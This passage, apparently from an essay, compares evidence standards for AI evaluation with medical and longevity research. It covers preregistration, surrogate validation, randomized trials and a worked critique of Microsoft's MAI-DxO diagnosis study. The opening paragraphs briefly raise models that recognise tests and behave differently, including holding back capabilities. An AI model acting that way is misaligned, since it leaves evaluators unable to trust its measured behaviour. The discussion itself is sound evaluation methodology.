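An AI model may pick up signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario or a familiar question format, and may behave differently than in ordinary use, whereas a mouse in a drug trial ages the same way whether or not anyone is recording its lifespan. A larger AI test wouldn't fix the problem, because every question could carry the same signs.

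Medical trials have a related problem, since people who know which treatment they are getting may report different symptoms. Researchers address this by hiding the treatment, as they did in the trial of the dog supplement. Hiding the whole test from a model is harder, because testers have to make an invented situation look real. The premise that evidence misleads for the same reasons in both fields is weak here. This difference gives people another reason to doubt AI tests, and they can't learn much about it from mouse studies.

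The problem of models recognizing tests is most serious when a good result means that the model did not do something, such as deceive a user. It matters much less for successes that anyone can check. A model that recognizes a test might hold back a proof it could have produced, but it can't make a false proof pass a sound checker.

### Unequal costs of error

In longevity research, the usual worry is that people will pay for treatments that don't work. With AI, missing a real capability can be worse than believing in a false one, particularly if the capability is dangerous. Suppose a model might be able to help someone break into a power grid. Let p be the probability that it can, M the cost of taking no precautions if it can, and F the cost of taking precautions if it can't. Precautions are worthwhile when:

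p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F/(F + M)

If missing a real dangerous capability would be 20 times as bad as preparing for one that doesn't exist, precautions are worthwhile whenever the probability that the capability is real is above about 5%. A hospital choosing a diagnostic tool may have more to lose from believing a false claim. If buying a useless tool would be four times as bad as missing out on a good one, the hospital should wait until it is at least 80% sure the tool works.

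A negative test result may therefore not be enough to justify dropping the precautions. Suppose a test detects the dangerous ability 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the chance that the ability was present was 60% before the test, a negative result lowers it only to 24%, still far above the 5% threshold. If the chance was 10%, a negative result lowers it to about 2%, and the precautions are no longer worth taking.

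The premises about evidence don't depend on these harms, which affect what people should do rather than what they should believe. A 10% chance that a model is dangerous may justify precautions without justifying a headline that calls it dangerous. The formula is also easy to abuse, because anyone can justify any precaution by making M large enough. Precautions can also do harm, such as keeping a useful model from people who need it.

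Medicine has long required less evidence to monitor for a harm than to accept a benefit. The TRIIM researchers watched for signs of prostate cancer throughout their trial without waiting for proof that growth hormone caused it. Monitoring drugs for side effects is probably a better model for evaluating dangerous AI capabilities than searching for drugs that extend life.

### Was longevity research chosen because it disappointed?

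A critic could object that if someone picks a field because its claims have failed, and then uses it to predict that AI claims will fail, the choice of field has decided the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a clearly superior rival analogy can defeat an argument from analogy, so it is fair to ask what a comparison with a more successful field would suggest.

Painkillers are one candidate. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds as treatments for muscle spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S shape, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine, so he guessed that it might also relieve pain. Tests in rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people confirmed the guess, and meperidine became widely known as the painkiller Demerol.

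A curled tail is a much stranger surrogate than an epigenetic clock, but it led to the right answer. Pain relief was also quick to test, because a painkiller works within hours and a patient can report the result. In that respect, AI resembles painkiller research more than longevity research. Someone who used painkiller research as the comparison would expect more early signs of success to hold up and be quicker to fund the next test.

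This example is selected too, since the encyclopedia uses it to illustrate a good analogy and its account includes no compounds that curled tails without relieving pain. We can't infer from one success how often such signs were right, just as we can't infer from a list of failed longevity drugs how often AI claims are wrong.

The conclusion about method would be much the same if AI were compared with a field other than aging research. Researchers tested meperidine in people before calling it an effective painkiller, and osteoporosis researchers compared bone density with actual fractures across many trials before the FDA accepted bone density as a surrogate for fractures. These successful fields used checks that many longevity claims lacked. However, the prediction that most AI claims will fail depends heavily on which field is used for comparison, and neither painkillers nor longevity drugs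 can settle it. Settling it would require listing AI claims before anyone knew which were true, then checking every one.

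## Evidentiary standards that could carry over

Medical researchers register a trial's main outcome measure in a public database when they plan the trial, before anyone knows the results. AI testers could adopt this practice and several others from medicine and aging research, each of which prevents a particular mistake but has a drawback.

### Registering a test in advance

A registration states what the researchers will measure, how they will analyze it and what would count as success. This makes it hard to pick the most flattering outcome afterwards. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when registration had become standard. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because newer treatments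 also had to improve on better ordinary care.

For an AI test, the plan would list the model version, benchmarks, test setup, number of runs and comparison model. Writing it would take perhaps a day. A company that wants to keep an unreleased product secret could leave the plan with a third party and publish it alongside the results.

AI developers can easily cheat when they register a test in advance. A drug company can hardly run a secret trial first, since the trial would need thousands of patients and several years. But an AI developer can run a benchmark in an afternoon, see the score, and then register a test it knows the model will pass. Registration therefore helps most when an outside group writes new questions that the developer hasn't seen.

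Registration also shouldn't stop researchers from reporting unexpected results, as long as they say which results they had planned to look for. OpenAI could not have predicted which open problems its model would solve, but that doesn't make the proofs any weaker.

### Reporting every attempt

Under this standard, a developer reports how many model versions, runs and problems it tried, including the failures. Readers can then calculate a success rate and account for the chance that the best of many scores was partly luck. Reporting these numbers takes almost no work, but companies may not want rivals to learn how often their models fail.

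It is also unclear what counts as an attempt. A developer may save hundreds of versions of a model during training and test them all automatically, and a complete list would tell readers little. In such cases, it is simpler for the developer to pick the best version on one set of questions, then test it once on a second set. The luck that helped that version win the first time doesn't carry over, so it no longer matters how many versions the developer tried.

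In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend that medical AI teams compare a new version with the one it would replace, using sealed cases that played no part in development. They point out that a sealed set loses its independence once its results start to guide revisions, so someone has to keep supplying new cases.

Testing on new cases doesn't help if the scoring is faulty. Doctors can't read everything that medical AI writes, so many teams use an AI judge, a model that grades another model's text. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to one judge, but by only 13.1 points according to a judge from a different model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. A team that relied on the first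 judge would have been wrong about whether the new prompt was better, even if it had disclosed every attempt.

### Validating a surrogate before relying on it

Osteoporosis researchers showed across many trials that drugs with larger effects on bone density tended to prevent more fractures. The equivalent for AI would be a plot of benchmark scores against success at real work, with one point per model. Requiring such evidence guards against the mistake doctors made with encainide and flecainide, which improved a marker but killed patients.

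Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue in *Position* that medical AI is repeating an error medicine tried to correct in the 1990s, when trials had come to focus on surrogates such as blood measurements. Researchers now test whether AI systems can diagnose illness or predict its course, but seldom test whether patients do better. In Kaul and Khurshid's comparison of medical models, only small models that process sequences of medical events rather than language were trained on real patients' treatments and results.

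They want researchers to train and test models on far more data of this kind. That is sensible, but much of that data would come from ordinary medical records, which have the same weakness as the patient records on metformin. Doctors choose treatments for a reason, so patients who get different treatments usually differ in other ways too. Data from randomized trials would avoid this problem, but there is much less of it.

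Every point on such a plot requires a study of outcomes, which is why the bone density work took 12 years. The work could be much quicker for AI when outcomes arrive soon, as with freelance projects. But 20 models would give only a rough answer. If the measured correlation were 0.6, the true value could easily be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8, and the uncertainty would be greater if several of the models were closely related.

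A validated benchmark can also stop being valid, because developers have more reason to train for a score once buyers trust it. Bone density is less prone to this problem. The FDA's accepting it as a measure doesn't change people's bones, though it may change which drugs companies develop. Testers would need to recheck a benchmark with each new generation of models.

### Matching the claim to the test

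If nobody has validated a benchmark, a developer can still make a narrower claim that the test supports. To check whether a claim matches the test, Stanford HAI's framework uses five kinds of validity. Two are construct validity and external validity, and the other three are:

- **Content validity:** the test covers all the relevant cases.
- **Criterion validity:** the results agree with an established standard.
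- **Consequential validity:** the test's designers have considered what happens when people interpret and use the score.

The brief applies these to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions that even experts with PhDs get right only 65% of the time. It considers three claims that someone might make about a model with a high score:

| Claim | Does GPQA support it? | What is missing |
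|---|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. | For the most part | Guidance on how to interpret the score |
| It can answer graduate-level questions across specialized sciences. | Only partly | Other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and open-ended questions |
| It has general graduate-level reasoning ability. | Largely not | Other kinds of reasoning, tasks outside science, and comparisons with established tests |

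Anyone can do this exercise with almost no resources, but the verdicts are matters of judgment, as the brief notes, and there is no rule for how much evidence is enough. A developer could work through all five kinds of validity and decide each in its own favor.

The framework would be more useful as a legal requirement. Stanford HAI proposes requiring an AI system's developer to state which claims its tests support, and why, before anyone deploys the system in a critical area such as healthcare. The developer might still exaggerate, but outsiders would have a specific claim to check.

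### Testing at several sites

The ITP tests each drug at three laboratories at once, which exposes results that depend on local conditions. AI testers could do the same, often cheaply, although broad collections of benchmarks can be expensive. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single run of one such collection, HELM, on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees and 20,000 hours on powerful chips, even though two companies let the testers use their models for free.

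Copying the ITP's design would achieve little, however. Its laboratories have different animals, staff and buildings, whereas three AI groups that send the same questions to the same model will all get the same inflated score if the model was trained on the answers.

Groups testing a capability claim would learn more if each wrote its own questions from a shared description and built its own software around the model. Suppose a model scores 80% on the developer's benchmark and 61%, 63% and 60% on three new versions written by other groups. The new versions might be harder, but if people find all four equally difficult, the developer's score is probably too high.

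Testing at several sites is as valuable in a trial of people using AI as in any medical trial. Hospitals differ in their patients, staff and computer systems, so a tool that helps at one may be a nuisance at another.

### Randomized trials of AI use

People who choose to use AI differ from people who don't, so comparing the two groups can't show what AI contributed. A randomized trial solves this by letting chance decide who gets it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper, sets out the most detailed proposal for running such trials. It has five principles:

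1. **Construct validity.** The outcome should be the ability that matters, such as sound diagnosis, and not just something easy to count, such as speed.
2. **Internal validity.** The researchers should be able to show that access to AI caused the difference.
3. **External validity.** They should say which people, tasks and settings the result applies to.
4. **Statistical conclusion validity.** The data should be strong enough for the conclusion.
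5. **Transparency, repeatability and verification.** Other people should be able to see what the researchers did, rerun the analysis and check the result.

The paper derives 33 guidelines from these, and many deal with problems that drug trials rarely have. Participants in the group without AI may secretly use a chatbot, so researchers should log what everyone does and analyze people by the group they were assigned to. The developer may update the model halfway through, so the study should use a fixed version. The group without AI should work with the same screen layout, minus the AI features, or the trial may measure the effect of a better interface. Any human graders shouldn't know which participants had AI.

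For new claims about AI's effects, the guidelines also replace the usual threshold of p < 0.05 with a stricter one, p < 0.005. In the earlier example, ten of 100 supplements work, and trials detect a real benefit 80% of the time. Lowering the rate of false positives from 5% to 0.5% in those trials would reduce the share of positive results that are false from 36% to about 5%.

Meeting this standard while keeping an 80% chance of detecting a real effect requires about 70% more participants. For an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, that means roughly 330 people instead of 200. Checking whether AI helps beginners more than experts takes about four times as many participants as checking for an overall effect.

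The guidelines' cheapest idea is a template for stating results. A claim should name the people and tasks, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, the comparison and the period, and then say where more evidence is needed. METR's first developer trial would read like this:

When 16 experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects in early 2025, being allowed to use AI tools increased their time per task by an estimated 19% (2% to 39%). Claims about other developers, other projects or later tools need further evidence.

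A reader of that sentence would not conclude that AI slows programmers down in general. The interval also implies a p-value of about 0.03, so the slowdown would not meet the guidelines' threshold for a new claim.

The paper acknowledges that no one has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. It also offers no shorter version, on the grounds that strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. That is true of a single study, but a list of 33 requirements may discourage small teams from running trials at all. METR's study of 16 developers provided useful evidence, although a strict reviewer could have rejected it for its small sample.

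Medicine also has rules for what researchers must report. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomized trials, including the version of the algorithm and how people interacted with it. TRIPOD-LLM, which Gallifant and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, has 19 main items and 50 subitems for medical studies of language models, including studies without randomization. Such checklists take little effort to use and would fix some common omissions, such as missing model settings, but researchers can report every item and still measure the wrong outcome.

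Speed is a more serious obstacle. By the time researchers publish a year-long trial, the model they tested may be out of date. They can partly get around this by enrolling people continuously and analyzing the results by model version, although each version then has fewer participants. They may also struggle to find people willing to work without AI, as METR did, and may have to compare two AI systems instead. Some claims don't need this kind of trial. An AI system that proves a theorem on its own, for example, has no human user to randomize.

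### Provisional acceptance with a deadline

Strict standards can keep a useful product from people for years. The FDA began its accelerated approval program in 1992 to shorten such delays. Under the program, a company may sell a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails. Several HIV drugs reached patients early this way, and later trials confirmed their benefit.

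In 2011, the FDA approved Makena, a drug for preventing preterm birth, because an earlier trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks. The agency took this as a sign that babies would be healthier. A larger trial, published in 2019, found no reduction in preterm births and no benefit to babies, but doctors could still prescribe the drug until the FDA withdrew approval in 2023.

A hospital or regulator could treat AI systems similarly, allowing limited use while a confirmatory study runs. Abou Mrad and colleagues would base the amount of evidence required on the possible harm, the number of patients affected and how easily the hospital can reverse the change. For a minor change, a blinded comparison and a closely watched rollout might be enough. They recommend that high-risk systems trained on an AI judge's scores remain investigational until an independent study supports their use. They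 also want hospitals to decide in advance what level of performance would make them switch back to the old version.

Monitoring a product after release can reveal problems that trials were too small to find. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a US database of vaccine side effects, which helped researchers discover that COVID-19 vaccines could cause heart inflammation. Health officials then issued a warning and adjusted their dosage advice for boys aged 12 to 17. A database of AI failures could serve the same purpose, but only if companies and users reported failures reliably.

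Makena illustrates the main weakness of provisional acceptance. Once a product is on sale, its maker has little reason to hurry a study that could end those sales, and customers come to depend on it. Permission for an AI system should therefore expire on a fixed date unless the study has reported a benefit. Because the developer may replace the model before then, the terms would also have to specify which changes require a new test. Retesting every small update would be expensive, but without any retesting the permission would still be based on a model that is no longer in use.

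### Did such rules work for longevity?

Longevity research had good standards long before most of the industry followed them. The 2026 *Nature Medicine* editorial *Anti-aging interventions need less hype and more clinical evidence* says the field still needs reliable biomarkers and solid evidence that treatments are safe and effective. Companies sell treatments without waiting for either. *The Rise of Longevity Clinics*, published in *Aging*, describes clinics that charge from €10,000 to more than €100,000 a year for programs without sufficient clinical validation. The *New York Times* article *What, exactly, is longevity medicine?* reports that some clinics and companies offer supplements, scans and infusions with little evidence behind them, though it also describes practitioners who work in good faith.

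The ITP's rules have worked well for the drugs it tests, because its laboratories run the experiments and publish the failures. Supplement makers don't have to follow such rules, and their customers rarely demand that they do. Even a proper trial may not restrain advertising, as the dispute over the dog supplement LeapYears showed.

Standards affect what companies sell only if someone can refuse to approve, buy or pay for a product that doesn't meet them. The FDA can do this for drugs. Most AI products are closer to supplements, since a company can usually release a chatbot or coding tool without proving that it improves anyone's work.

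A company can try an AI coding tool for a month and look at the results, whereas a person who takes a longevity supplement can't tell whether it is working. But users' impressions aren't enough, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The company needs to measure the work, ideally with some tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

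Rules also achieve little if nobody pays for the studies, as TAME's advocates have found. Bozrova reports that in March 2026 ARPA-H, a US agency that funds ambitious health research, allocated $144 million to developing biomarkers of aging and testing drugs to slow it. That is nearly three times what TAME still needs. Funding the biomarkers and the drug tests together makes sense, because the program can't show that a biomarker is a good surrogate unless some of the drugs work.

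Governments face a similar choice about AI evaluation. If they require outside tests but don't fund them, developers will probably pay for the tests. Weidinger and colleagues argue for investing in institutions, citing the FDA's ability to run large, long experiments that scattered researchers could not have organized. Without the legal power to obtain models before release, a public agency would still depend on developers' goodwill.

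### What aging research could borrow from AI

AI researchers have long used hidden test sets and public contests, and aging research could use more of both. Since 1994, entrants in CASP, a famous biology contest, have predicted the shapes of proteins that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did extremely well in 2020. Because entrants could not have seen the answers, biologists had good reason to believe the result, and the contest helped people accept an exciting AI claim that was true.

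Aging researchers could do the same with epigenetic clocks. The organizers would hold blood samples from people whose later health they know, give entrants the DNA measurements, and score their predictions of who fell ill or died. This would stop teams from choosing whichever clock suited their data. The Biomarkers of Aging Consortium started a similar contest in 2024.

Under Prentice's criterion, a clock that predicts deaths must also capture a treatment's effect to count as a surrogate. A harder contest would test this with stored blood from finished randomized trials. Entrants would receive samples from before and after treatment, with the groups labeled only A and B, and predict which group had fewer deaths or illnesses, and by how much. Some trials of blood pressure drugs or statins might be suitable, since those drugs are known to prevent deaths even if they don't slow aging. The organizers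 should also include drugs that did nothing or did harm, so that entrants can't win by counting every change as a benefit.

Such a contest would be limited because few trials stored suitable blood from both before and after treatment, and some participants may not have agreed to this use. With only ten trials, a clock no better than chance would pick the better group in at least eight of them about 5% of the time. If 50 such clocks were entered, two or three would probably do this well by luck. The organizers would therefore need to limit entries per team and retest the leading clocks on other trials. A clock that did well with heart drugs might also fail with a drug that works through a different mechanism.

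### A worked example: Microsoft's MAI-DxO

In October 2026 Microsoft published in *Science* a study of MAI-DxO, an AI system for diagnosing illness. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency department cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

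An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), explains how the researchers turned each journal case into an interactive exercise. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. A second model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case file and releases only what is asked for. A third model compares the answer with the published diagnosis and scores it from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as correct.

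MAI-DxO has an existing language model play five doctors, who list possible diseases, choose tests, challenge the leading theory, watch costs and check for mistakes.

This is a much better test than a multiple-choice exam, because the system has to decide what to find out. The researchers also checked for several artifacts:

- **Leaks.** The gatekeeper knows the diagnosis and could give it away. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems, and decided that none had revealed the answer.
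- **Invented results.** When someone ordered a test that was not in the original case, the gatekeeper made up a plausible result. Replying "not available" would have hinted that the test was a wrong turn.
- **Scoring errors.** Physicians graded 112 answers themselves, half from the AI system and half from people. They disagreed with the scoring model on five, and in four of those the model had been too strict.
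- **Contamination.** The researchers set aside the 56 newest cases, many of them published after the models' training had ended.

None of these problems seems large enough to explain a gap of 47 points. Chance can't explain it either, because the margin of error on the system's score is about ±4 points with 304 cases and would be only about ±10 with 56.

The comparison group matters more. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, announced that the system's success rate was "more than four times higher" than that of experienced physicians. But the 21 doctors, all generalists, had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues (The Stack, *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*). They got about 20% right. In the 2026 study, doctors got 22% without references and 36% with them, so the system's success rate was about 2.3 times that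 of doctors with references, and 1.7 times on the emergency cases.

Even doctors who can consult references may be the wrong comparison. The Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) cites TechCrunch's objection that in a real hospital, specialists or a team would handle such difficult cases. The MAI-DxO study didn't measure how well either would have done.

A second comparison shows what MAI-DxO itself adds. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly without MAI-DxO, at an estimated $7,850 per case in tests and visits. With MAI-DxO, the same model diagnosed 79.9% correctly for $2,397 per case, or 85.5% for $7,184. So most of the accuracy came from the underlying model, and MAI-DxO's clearest contribution was to make diagnosis cheaper.

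The study supports the claim that, on simulated cases, MAI-DxO reached the documented diagnosis much more often than generalist physicians who could consult references. The cases were built from hospital records and published reports, and an AI model supplied the findings on request. The result is important, and the use of simulated patients is not enough reason to dismiss it, because the doctors did badly on the same patients.

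The score doesn't show that the system diagnoses patients better than doctors do in ordinary practice, or that patients would be healthier if hospitals used it. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. The score might not carry over to ordinary practice for at least three reasons.

First, the gatekeeper answers in clear clinical language. Real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and mention symptoms in a confusing order. In the chatbot trial described earlier, members of the public did far worse with the models' help than the models did alone. MAI-DxO would probably lose less accuracy if doctors used it, but a simulation can't show how much less.

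Second, journals publish unusual cases, and the emergency cases came from admission records, so people with minor complaints are largely missing. Suppose ten of 1,000 patients have a rare, serious disease, and the system recognizes it in eight of them. If it also wrongly suspects the disease in 2% of the other 990, about 20 of the 28 patients it flags won't have the disease, and some of those 20 would have unnecessary scans or biopsies.

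Third, the score counts only the final diagnosis. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which language models did well at naming the final diagnosis but worse at producing the list of possible diagnoses that a doctor needs early on. That study tested ordinary language models, so MAI-DxO, which keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, may do better.

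Microsoft has arranged to study MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The safest first step would be to run it without showing its suggestions to the treating doctors, so that researchers could compare them with the eventual diagnoses without affecting care. If it did well, the next study should be a randomized trial at several hospitals, in which doctors in both groups could consult specialists as usual but only one group could also use MAI-DxO. The researchers would register the main outcome in advance, for example whether a patient came to serious harm within 90 days because of a late or wrong diagnosis. Reviewers who didn't know the patient's group would assess that outcome. The trial should also track tests, costs and false alarms.

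Such a trial would have to be large. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients harmed in the two groups, the number of patients needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold, is about:

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If ordinary care harmed 10% of patients in this way and the system reduced that to 8%, the trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group, or about 5,400 under the stricter p < 0.005 threshold. It would need even more if researchers assigned whole hospitals or shifts, so that doctors didn't keep switching between working with and without the system. But a busy emergency department sees thousands of patients a month, and each patient's result would be known within 90 days, so a group of hospitals could finish in far less time than the five years TAME would take.
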